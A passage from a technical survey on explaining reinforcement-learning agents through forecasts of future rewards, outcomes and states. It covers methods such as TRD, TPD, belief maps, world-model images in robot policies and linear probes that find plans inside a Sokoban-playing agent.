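Explaining a choice also requires forecasts for actions that the agent doesn't take, so the data have to come from a policy that explores. Simply averaging what happens $h$ steps after each action in those data would include the results of all the later exploratory actions.

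TPD avoids this with fixed-horizon learning. It estimates the total outcome up to each step, starting with the shortest horizon. If $F_h$ is the total up to and including step $h$, then

$$F_h(s,a) \to o + \gamma\,F_{h-1}(s',a'), \qquad O_h = \frac{F_h - F_{h-1}}{\gamma^h}$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the policy being explained, regardless of what the exploring agent did next. When $\gamma = 1$, as it was for the explainers in the experiments, $O_h$ is the difference between two consecutive totals. If the chance of picking up a passenger by step 4 is 0.3 and by step 5 is 0.9, the chance of a pickup at step 5 is 0.6.

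Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a version of the Taxi problem with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of traffic. A failed move leaves the cab where it is but still uses the fuel. The agent earns 10 points for picking up the passenger and 20 for delivering them. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for running out of fuel.

In one comparison, the cab is in the same position with either 10 or 9 units of fuel. With 10 units, it will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, delaying the pickup and delivery until step 18 or later. The forecasts therefore show a threshold in the policy. A saliency map might highlight the fuel gauge in both cases, but it wouldn't show that the cab goes to the petrol station first when it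 has one unit less.

Even with 10 units, the cab has some chance of refuelling, because it will change course if it meets traffic early on. An observer who didn't know about the traffic could learn about it from the forecast.

In another state, the agent moves south, although moving east would lead it to refuel. If it goes south, it will most likely make a pickup at step 2 and a delivery at step 7, but it also has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The agent takes this risk because the eastern route is longer and about as risky. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that designers could use such forecasts to adjust the reward function, for instance by raising the penalty for an empty tank if they want more cautious driving.

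Because this version of Taxi is small, the researchers could calculate the exact probabilities and compare them with the forecasts. The root-mean-square error was about 2 percentage points or less for every event, both for the actions the agent chose and for those it didn't. But most events are unlikely at most steps, and probabilities close to zero are easy to predict. The largest errors ranged from 12 to 28 percentage points for chosen actions, and from 21 to 78 for the others. A comparison with a rejected action can therefore be badly wrong in a particular state, even though most comparisons are accurate.

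The errors were mainly underestimates, because all the explainers' values started at zero and an underestimate at one horizon carries over to the next. TPD calculates the probability that the trip is already over by subtracting the probabilities of all other events from 1, so this probability comes out too high. The researchers therefore label it "terminated/unknown" in their charts.

Each explainer also trained for five million steps, ten times as many as the policy it explained, and used a table with an entry for every state. An Atari game has too many possible screens for such a table, so the accuracy in Taxi is weak evidence of how well TPD would do there.

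### What lies beyond the horizon

Both methods stop listing rewards at some point. If the list covers $H$ steps and no reward is larger than 1, the value of everything after it can be as large as

$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \gamma^{H+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.99, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the graph shows only the first 40 steps, later rewards can account for 0.99⁴⁰ × 100, or about 67, which is two-thirds of the value.

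The same share applies to any steady stream of rewards, whatever their size, because each block of 40 steps is worth 0.99⁴⁰ times the block before it.

| Steps listed | Share left over, γ = 0.95 | Share left over, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | less than 0.1% | 5% |

If each action lasts four frames, 40 steps of an Atari game take less than three seconds. The Space Invaders forecast, with its four rewards, may therefore show a fairly small part of the agent's value estimate. The share will be larger if the agent is likely to lose a life soon, and smaller if the next 40 steps bring unusually little reward.

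Unlike TPD, TRD estimates the remainder, so a display could show how much of the value the graph leaves out. The remainder hardly matters in Taxi, because the explainers predict 30 steps ahead and even a trip with a fuel stop usually ends by then.

The problem is worst when rewards are rare. If an agent gets a single reward after 200 steps, the list will be 40 zeros and a remainder equal to the Q-value, which is no more informative than the Q-value alone. Towers acknowledges that TRD works mainly where rewards are frequent, and expects a much longer list to add noise.

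Grouping steps is the easiest way to make the list of expected rewards reach further ahead. Forty groups of eight steps cover 320 steps and, if rewards arrive steadily, leave only 4 per cent of the value in the remainder. Towers and colleagues tested groups of up to six steps, but their lists reached only about 25 steps ahead. They also found that single-step entries helped the student match the teacher's Q-values.

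Groups can vary in size. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) describes how to predict reward along a logarithmically compressed timeline, which is precise for the near future and coarser further out. This suits explanation quite well, since a viewer may care whether a reward is one step away or five, but rarely whether it is 201 or 205.

Estimating value with several discount factors can also show when rewards will come, provided that all the estimates describe the same policy. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to estimate values over several time horizons at once. The aim was to imitate how people and animals seem to discount the future, but learning the extra estimates often improved the agents' play as well. At the Ms. Pacman junction from the first section, the power pill is worth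 40.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 12.5 with a factor of 0.5. The ratio is 3.24, which is (0.9 / 0.5)², so the pill must be two steps away. Separating many rewards this way would take many discount factors and very accurate estimates.

A longer list is only useful if its distant entries are reliable, and some evidence suggests they may not be. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested critics for language-model agents on two benchmarks, ALFWorld, which has household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It grouped decisions as near, middle or far by the number of steps remaining. The critics' estimates became less accurate with distance, and for far decisions their accuracy at picking the better of two actions approached chance. This result may not carry over to the lists, because these critics predict a single total and their tasks differ greatly from Atari games.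 Towers and colleagues checked the students' scores and total Q-values, but those checks don't establish whether rewards arrive at the steps where the list puts them.

### What averages and clipping hide

Each entry in a TRD list is an average, so a small, certain reward can look the same as a large, unlikely one. In Ms. Pacman's ordinary scoring, a dot is worth 10 points and the fourth ghost eaten in a row is worth 1,600. A certain dot and a 1-in-160 chance of that ghost would both appear as an expected reward of 10.

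DQN agents for Atari avoid this confusion because their training clips rewards to between −1 and 1. When every reward is either 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance of receiving a reward of 1. Towers and colleagues therefore interpret the height of each peak as the agent's confidence.

However, the graph doesn't show whether the agent expects a dot, a cherry or the fourth ghost, because clipping makes each count as 1. This matches the agent's training, which used the clipped rewards and gave it no reason to prefer a ghost to a dot at the same distance. But viewers who know the game's scoring could easily assume that a tall peak means a lot of points.

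Low peaks can mislead people too. Suppose an agent is certain to hit one alien in the next ten steps, and the hit is equally likely at each step. The graph will show an expected reward of 0.1 at each step, just as it would for ten separate 10 per cent chances. But with separate chances, there is a 35 per cent chance that the agent will get no reward. The fourth Space Invaders reward, which spreads over steps 30 to 40, might be low for either reason. Grouping the steps doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the expected total is 1 in both.

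TPD's event probabilities solve part of this problem. If a set of events covers everything that can happen in a step, and each event always brings the same reward, the expected reward at step $h$ is

$$R_h = \sum_k r_k\,E_{h,k}$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for event $k$ and $E_{h,k}$ is its probability at step $h$. A forecast of −50 might mean a certain loss of 50 or an even chance of losing 100. With separate probabilities for each event, as in the taxi example, the viewer can see which it is. Somebody has to define the events, much as somebody has to name the sources when splitting the value by component.

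Even then, separate probabilities don't show which events occur together. A chart may show some chance that the taxi refuels and some chance that it delivers early, although no single trip could include both.

Towers proposes learning a full probability distribution for the reward at each step. This would distinguish small, certain rewards from large, unlikely ones without a list of events, but it would still treat each step separately.

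### The retrained agent and the original

A TRD agent is a new network. Towers suggests using it either to replace the original agent or to explain that agent while it stays in use.

If the agent with the split value estimate replaces the original, the explanation describes the agent in use. That agent acts on the sums of the entries in its lists, so the entries are part of how it makes decisions.

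If the student serves only to explain its teacher, it stands in for an agent that may behave differently. In Ms. Pacman, the student scored 13 per cent more than its teacher, which suggests, unless the difference is due to chance, that the two don't always make the same moves. Similar scores and average Q-values wouldn't prove that they do.

Further training can change an agent's choices quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a DQN-type agent's preferred action changes during training on Atari games. A single update changed it in about 10 per cent of states. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, the figure was still about 5 per cent. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, the median answer was 1,000.

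Many of these changes probably matter little, since they were less common when the best action was well ahead of the next best. QDagger also keeps pulling the student towards its teacher, which should limit the differences. But people often want an explanation when two actions seem equally good, which is when the student and teacher are most likely to choose different actions.

Agents that always make the same choices can still rely on different inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to copy the same expert, starting each from different random parameters. Using a program that checks every situation a policy can reach, they found networks that behaved identically but gave different rankings of input importance. Their environments were far simpler than an Atari game, but the result means that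 a student's map for the reward 40 steps ahead might not match what the teacher relies on, even if they play identically.

TPD avoids most of this because its explainers forecast outcomes under the original policy. But they learn from what happens in the environment, not from the agent's value estimate. In the earlier example of the missing bridge, an explainer trained after the bridge was gone would correctly forecast that the agent will end up at the riverbank. It wouldn't show the reason, which is that the agent's value estimate still includes a reward on the other side.

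### Simulating the future instead

TRD retrains the agent and TPD trains separate explainers, but neither step is necessary with a simulator. *TalkToAgent* splits a Q-value by source and by time, using simulation because it works on an agent that has already been trained. The paper follows an earlier method that generates the most probable course of events after an action.

Ruggeri and colleagues object that the most probable course can leave out much of what might happen. In their taxi example, the most probable course for a trip of nine moves has no traffic, but the chance of such a trip is only 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. A viewer who saw only that course would not learn why the agent sometimes turns back for fuel.

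*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) represents several possible courses of action as a tree. Its method, SPOT, starts from the current state and samples actions from the agent's policy. It makes one branch for each distinct action, records how often that action was sampled, and uses a simulator to find the next state. It then repeats this from each new state down to a chosen depth. Each node can also store the reward and the agent's value estimate.

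The path through the most common actions shows what the agent will probably do. For comparison, SPOT also follows the path that starts with the second most common action. Unlike a list of averages, a path shows which events belong to the same future.

Gozlan and Goldman demonstrate SPOT on a simulated road junction, where an agent recommends changes to the traffic lights and a human operator accepts or rejects them. The tree showed later effects that did not appear in scores of each input's importance at a single moment. This is a case study, and it includes a disruption the researchers designed to expose that weakness of importance scores. They have not yet tested whether operators make better decisions with the tree.

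SPOT simulates only one next state for each action, so a tree for the taxi might include a traffic jam at one point and miss it at another, without showing how likely the jam was. For agents that choose by Q-values, SPOT uses a softmax to turn the values into probabilities. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, it samples the less valuable one 27 per cent of the time, although a DQN would never take that action except during deliberate exploration.

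The tree can also grow very quickly. If an agent might take any of nine actions at each step, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 possible endings after five steps. Searching the tree to a depth of 40, which TRD covers with one pass through a network, is practical only if the policy nearly always prefers a single action.

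## Showing the states an agent expects to reach

A forecast of rewards might show that a taxi agent expects 20 points in nine steps, but not which route it expects to take. Yau and colleagues add a second table, called a belief map, that records the future states each Q-value is based on. Their two-route example shows that the finished Q-values may not be enough to recover those states, so the agent has to build the belief map during training.

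For each action in each state, a table of Q-values has one number, while a belief map has a grid of numbers, written $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, with a cell for every state and action that could come later. Each cell gives the number of times the agent expects to take that later action in that later state, with more distant visits counted for less.

### An update that mirrors Q-learning

Whenever the agent corrects a Q-value, it also corrects the matching grid:

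$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^{+}) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a grid with a 1 in the cell for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^{+}$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ in place of the reward. The agent doesn't use the map, so keeping one doesn't change what it learns or does.

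At the Ms. Pacman junction from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, the finished grid for going right has a 1 for the junction, 0.9 for the next square and 0.81 for the square beside the power pill. Multiplying each cell by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 50 = 40.5, which is the Q-value. Yau and colleagues call a belief map consistent if this holds for every state and action:

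$$\sum_{x,b} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[x,b]\;R(x,b) = Q(s,a)$$

They prove by induction that a map is consistent throughout training if both tables start at zero. Before the first update, both sides of the equation are 0. Suppose the equation holds before some later update. The update moves the Q-value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a^{+})$, and moves the grid the same fraction towards $\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\mathbf{H}(s',a^{+})$. Multiplying the grid's target by the rewards gives the Q-value's target, so the two sides stay equal.

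The equation holds even when the estimates are wrong. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and Ms. Pacman has just eaten the power pill for the first time, the Q-value for that move is 25 and the corresponding cell of the map contains 0.5. That move always gets her the pill, so 0.5 is too low, but multiplying it by the pill's reward still gives exactly 25.

If the map starts with random numbers, the first step of the proof fails. In a table, the mismatch fades as training goes on. With a DQN, a second network has to learn the map, and both networks start from random parameters, so Yau and colleagues offer no guarantee of a match. The second step fails too, because each correction to a network also changes its outputs for similar states, and the two networks' outputs may not change in the same way.

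Checking whether the map still adds up to the Q-value is only a partial test, because cells without a reward contribute nothing to the sum. A network could place Ms. Pacman in the wrong corridor for two steps and still pass the test, as long as it assigned 0.81 to the power pill's cell.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

In blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over (going bust). The agent can hit (take another card) or stick (stop). The consistency proof requires the state and action to determine the reward, but the result of sticking depends on the dealer's cards. Yau and colleagues therefore added four final states, for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

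For a player with 10 against a dealer showing 7, the map for hitting shows that the agent expects to keep taking cards until its total is high. The map peaks at 20 because tens and face cards all count as 10. When the player has 17 against a dealer's 9, subtracting one action's map from the other's shows that hitting makes a loss more likely, which is why an agent should stick.

Cartpole is a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The positions and speeds vary continuously, so Yau and colleagues sorted them into 162 bins. The simulation is deterministic, but the agent's belief map shows much more uncertainty about the future because the agent receives only the current bin, and different states within a bin can lead to different futures.

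Two cartpole agents, trained with different algorithms, preferred opposite actions in the same bin. One agent's map showed that moving right would keep the cart stable and moving left would take it towards the edge, while the other's showed that moving left was safer. Both maps can be correct, since each describes what would happen under that agent's own policy.

In Taxi, the early maps overlay several possible routes, including those to the passenger and to the destination. As the trip goes on, they narrow to a single shortest path. Yau and colleagues compare the best action with the second-best by scaling both maps from 0 to 1 and separating the states the agent expects after only one of the actions from those it expects after both. In one position, this revealed two equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the cab where it was. The maps from a DQN agent were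 fuzzier but showed similar routes.

A belief map adds up visits at all future steps, so it doesn't show when each visit will happen. It also doesn't show which states belong to the same journey. If a taxi is equally likely to take either of two streets, the map colours both streets, but it also does so if the taxi will drive down one and back along the other.

### The successor representation

The belief map closely resembles the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to each future state $x$, and multiplying these numbers by the rewards gives the value estimate:

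$$M^{\pi}(s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t+k}=x] \,\Big|\, s_t=s\Bigr], \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_x M^{\pi}(s,x)\,R(x)$$

This separates where the agent will go from the reward it will get there. If the power pill's reward drops from 50 to 20, we can calculate the new value of going right without further learning, as 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. But the predicted visits still assume the old policy. Ms. Pacman should now go left for the dots, which are worth 27.1, so the visits predicted from squares before the junction are out of date.

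Yau and colleagues see the successor representation mainly as a way to help agents learn when their environment changes. But for explanation, they want a version that matches the agent's own Q-values, so they update both from the same experience. The map then contains the same mistakes as the Q-values. A successor representation calculated from the true rules of the game would give the true values rather than the ones the agent acts on.

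### Forecasts by simulation

Two years earlier, *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed running the agent forward in a model of its environment. If no model is available, a separate network can learn one. Starting from the present state, the method repeatedly takes the action the agent would choose and moves to the most probable next state.

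It then translates the result into terms people understand. In the example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. Classifiers label each simulated state (such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest") and label each outcome as good or bad. A template turns the labels into a sentence about what the agent will mostly do, what it will come across and what will happen to it as a result.

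The method can also answer a question such as "Why do you go up and then right, instead of right until you reach the wall and then up?" It builds a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions in the question:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus $Q_I$ shrinks with distance from the present state, so the second policy follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's usual behaviour. The explanation lists the outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other. Comparisons that change only a single action are weaker because the agent's later actions often compensate for the change. But the method needs a new policy for every question, so Towers considers it hard to use in complex environments.

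In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to those of a single action, and more information to less. The preference for whole-policy explanations may be because the grid was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious. The survey didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better.

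Contrastive explanations may also be less useful than people's questions suggest. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared explanations that describe a policy in full with ones that describe only how it differs from a known policy. Full explanations generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Readers of a contrastive explanation also have to keep the known policy in mind.

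*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead uses a model to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have chosen the action the user expected. In a user study, this helped people identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. The method is useful for someone who can change the environment but can't retrain the agent, although it doesn't show where the agent is heading now.

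### An agent that expects to go bust

A rollout in an accurate simulator shows what will happen, while a belief map shows the future states on which the agent's learned value estimate is based. The two can differ if the environment has changed (as with the missing bridge), the learning method is biased, or the agent trained on unrepresentative experience.

Yau and colleagues demonstrate the last case with two blackjack agents, one well trained and one that learned from a small, fixed set of stored experiences. The player has 7 and the dealer shows 5. No single card can take the player past 21, so hitting is safe. But the badly trained agent's map gives too much weight to going bust later in the hand, so the agent tends to stick too early.

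A rollout of this agent shows that it sticks early, but only the belief map shows why. Without the rollout, the map would suggest that the agent will often go bust, when its caution prevents that. A developer who saw both could conclude that the agent needs more varied experience, not a different reward. The researchers deliberately restricted this agent's experience, so the example shows that such a mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

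### When there are too many states

Belief maps suit small environments. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries, one for each state-action pair. A full belief map has a 3,000-cell grid for each pair, or 9 million cells in total. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for this, and even if a network could predict them all, the result would be too large for anyone to read.

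Yau and colleagues suggest replacing states with concepts that people have labelled. In chess, the map could then show that a move is likely to lead to a pinned knight, without listing every such position. They did not build such a system. It would work best if the concepts determined the rewards, since otherwise the map would no longer add up to the Q-value. As with reward components, someone would also have to choose the concepts in advance.

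Towers describes a similar, later method by Tsuchiya and colleagues that splits an agent's Q-value by the type of state in which the agent expects to collect reward. They applied it to managing a power system, with state types that people had defined beforehand.

### Clips of similar situations

Towers's Dataset Similarity Explanation finds a moment in recordings of the agent's past play that resembles the present one and shows what happened next, instead of listing states. For Atari games, he recorded 60,000 observations and actions from agents that had finished training.

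The method represents each observation by the activity in one of the network's hidden layers, compressed to two numbers. It finds the recorded observation closest to the current one and shows the 50 steps that followed, a five-second clip. It then excludes the moments around that observation and repeats the search, so the viewer sees two possible futures.

The method needs no simulator, retraining or labels, but it assumes that the agent behaves similarly in similar situations. Towers thinks this should be true of an agent that is no longer learning, but that depends on what "similar" means. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi agent in the previous section drives straight to its passenger, but with 9 it usually refuels first. The two states look almost identical, yet a clip of one would mislead viewers about the other. In Ms. Pacman, a clip in which the ghosts are edible could show the agent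 chasing a ghost that it is now about to flee.

The search also always returns a recording, even if the agent is in a situation it has never met before. The closest match may then be a poor one, and a viewer can judge it only by the clip's opening frame. Chance events can also make the agent's future differ from the clip. Because the clip shows what happened on another occasion, it can't reveal a mistaken expectation like the blackjack agent's.

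Towers asked 26 university students to rate several explanations on a five-point scale. The similarity clips averaged 3.5, compared with 2.5 for each of two types of saliency map. He also tested clips of whole "skills", which are sequences of actions that an algorithm had grouped together. These averaged 3.3, or 4.0 when shown with a short description of each skill. Yet his measurements showed that many of the skills had no consistent pattern of actions, and that their lengths ranged from one action to hundreds. People's ratings are therefore weak evidence that a clip is accurate, although the similarity clips later did well in a test where people had to identify an agent's goal.

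### Pictures from learned world models

Unlike a clip, which can show only a future that has already happened, a world model (a network that predicts what will follow from an action) can generate a new one. But agents that plan with such a model don't necessarily need it to produce pictures. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts future states as lists of numbers with no fixed visual meaning. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that also training MuZero to reconstruct its observations made the model more accurate but hardly changed the program's performance.

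*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examines the states MuZero predicts in two board games and three Atari games. The predictions become less accurate further ahead, but MuZero still plays well because its planning corrects for the errors. A picture of a state many steps ahead may therefore be wrong even when the chosen move is not.

Robot policies offer more direct evidence about whether a picture affects the action. *CoT-VLA* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy of the same name that takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put carrot on plate". The policy first generates a subgoal image, which shows how the scene should look a little later. It then generates ten actions from the instruction, the current image and the subgoal image. After carrying them out, the robot takes a new camera image and starts again.

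CoT-VLA learned from recorded demonstrations and from videos without action data, not from reward. It therefore has no return or value estimate to explain, and its subgoal image shows what tended to come next in similar recordings.

The subgoal image clearly affects what the robot does. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the generated images with real ones from a demonstration of an unfamiliar task, success rose from 20 to 60 per cent on one part of the test and from 0 to 40 per cent on the other. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five trials per task. Generating the images made the system about seven times slower.

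Sharper goal images don't always lead to better task performance. SUSIE, an earlier two-stage system, produced sharper goal images than CoT-VLA but succeeded less often on tasks with new objects or complicated instructions.

### Whether the action depends on the picture

Many newer robot policies are world action models, which learn to predict both video and actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes four designs. The first generates the future video and then works out actions from it. The second generates both together, the third uses only the video network's internal features, and the fourth predicts video only during training. Only the first design is sure to use the finished video as an input to the action, and a viewer can't tell from a generated video which design produced it.

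*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs using the same underlying network. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, a policy that skipped generating video when acting succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 and 91.3 per cent for two versions that generated it. Success fell to 83.8 per cent without any video prediction in training, so learning to predict video helped the robot even though generating it before each action did not.

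In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that this holds only under familiar conditions. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, they compared a policy that generates future video with one that leaves the future out when acting.

| Test | With future video | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed surroundings | 67.7% | 53.8% |
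| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, seen only on video | 69.9% | 5.9% |

Little of the difference came from finishing the video. The video network starts from random noise and removes it over ten passes. When Zhou and colleagues stopped after the first pass, with the future frames still pure noise, the policy kept almost all of its advantage. The other nine passes, which turn the noise into a recognisable picture, added less than two percentage points at best.

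In that system, the actions depend on features that the network computes while preparing to predict the future. The picture that a person would look at comes later and has little effect. *iWAM* (2026) uses the same idea to save time, taking features from a single pass without generating a future image. *GlanceWAM* (2026), however, reports a 7.8 per cent gain on simulated kitchen tasks from predicting images during use. Whether the picture affects the actions seems to depend on the design, so anyone who offers such a picture as an explanation should first replace or remove it and see whether the actions change.

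Even when a network produces video and actions together, the two may not match. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tracks a policy during training. The share of the policy's generated videos that showed a completed task rose from 18 to 50 per cent. When a separate world model predicted the results of the policy's actual actions, only 6 to 13 per cent of the predicted videos showed completion. The world model can be wrong too, but a gap this large suggests that the policy's videos showed success that its actions would not bring about.

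### Errors in longer forecasts

Errors tend to build up when a model predicts from its own predictions. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of an error that spoils all later steps, 82 per cent of ten-step forecasts will be sound, but only 45 per cent of forty-step forecasts will be. The same applies to the simulations of van der Waa and colleagues if they use a learned model. CoT-VLA limits this build-up by returning to a real camera image after every ten actions, although a bad subgoal image can still spoil those ten.

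The problem is worse when the policy also reacts to the generated images. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) tests robot policies entirely inside a world model, where the last predicted frame becomes the policy's next observation. If the model wrongly shows a cup in the gripper, the policy will go on to lift it. From then on, the forecast contains actions the robot would not have taken in reality.

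These errors often make the robot look more successful than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares videos from several world models with simulator runs of the same actions. The baseline models often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Further training on the effects of different actions cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites similar evidence that convincing videos can omit the effects of changes that should cause a failure.

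Comparing predicted frames with later camera images can catch some of these mistakes. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) describes a robot that predicted a closed door when the door was open, chose the wrong action and got stuck. Its method uses how well predicted outcomes match actual ones to help choose among possible actions.

However, a close match doesn't mean that the robot will succeed. *GreenWAM* (2026) includes a task in which a robot has to arrange blocks in a certain order. In one failed attempt, the predicted frames closely matched the camera images to the end, including the wrong order of the blocks. The frames accurately forecast what the robot would do, but someone who took them to show what it was meant to achieve would have concluded that its goal was to put the blocks in that order.

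## Finding plans inside the network

Some robot policies generate a picture of the future that has little effect on their actions. Another approach is to look for a plan in the activations a network already computes to choose an action.

Many networks that process images keep the layout of the image. Each layer holds a grid of numbers, called activations, and those at one position depend mainly on the matching part of the screen. If the activations for an empty square encode that a box will later move right from that square, a researcher can decode them and draw an arrow on the current frame to show that move. A saliency map measures only sensitivity to the frame's pixels.

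### Linear probes

The usual decoder is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. It computes a score for each possible answer $k$:

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights for that answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose a square has two activations, 0.5 and 2, and the weights are 0 and 1.5 for "right" and 2 and 0 for "never". The scores are 3 and 1, so the probe picks "right".

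A probe might succeed only because it computes the answer itself from the positions of walls and boxes, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw observation or on an untrained network. Even a probe that easily beats these baselines shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the network may not use it.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and watching what the agent does. In the example, adding the weights for "never" to the activations gives 2.5 and 2, which raises the score for "never" to 5 and leaves the score for "right" at 3. If the agent then stops pushing boxes off that square, the activations probably helped guide it.

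### Arrows on a Sokoban board

The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an actor-critic agent that solves 97.3 per cent of new levels with four boxes. The agent has no separate model of the game and no built-in search procedure.

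The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers of memory, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. Before each move, it updates all three layers three times, and each round is called a tick. DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before starting, which led earlier researchers to suspect that they plan.

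Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and trained probes for two of them:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction;
- whether a box will be pushed off the square again and, if so, in which direction.

Each probe outputs one of four directions or "never". The correct answers come from what the agent went on to do in that game, so the probe learns to predict the agent's behaviour rather than the best solution.

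The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions of a direction that are right with the share of real cases it finds, up to a maximum of 1. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. The same kind of probe trained on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Scores for the agent's own steps were lower, between 0.80 and 0.84 in the third layer.

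Each of these probes used only the 32 activations at one square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved them slightly, but it improved the probes trained on the raw board much more. The network therefore seems to store information about each square at that square, which makes the information easy to draw on the board.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths that link particular boxes to particular targets. The agent often has a complete solution very early in a level. Some arrows are wrong, mostly those for the agent's walks between pushes, but nearly all of these mistakes disappear as the game goes on.

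The arrows show where things will happen but not when, so if they show routes for two boxes, a viewer may not be able to tell which box the agent will push first. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of upcoming moves, such as left, left, up. They trained larger probes on a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board.

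### How the plan forms

The agent updates its memory in three ticks per move, so researchers can draw the arrows after each tick and watch them change. In Bush and colleagues' examples, several paths grow at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the first plan is to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would leave the agent unable to get to the far side of the box or reach another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that works.

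They also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. As those ticks passed, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent would do, measured across 1,000 games.

A further test used levels with one box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with the agent planning a path backwards from the far end, which takes longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor.

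The agent doesn't always revise a finished plan. When researchers removed a wall partway through a level and opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of the five published examples. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent marks some routes as complete and stops working on them.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

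| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | With random weights | Box takes long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows also changed to show the new route, so the interventions seem to alter the plan and not just the next move. Random weights sometimes worked too, but their success varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to stop the agent from taking it.

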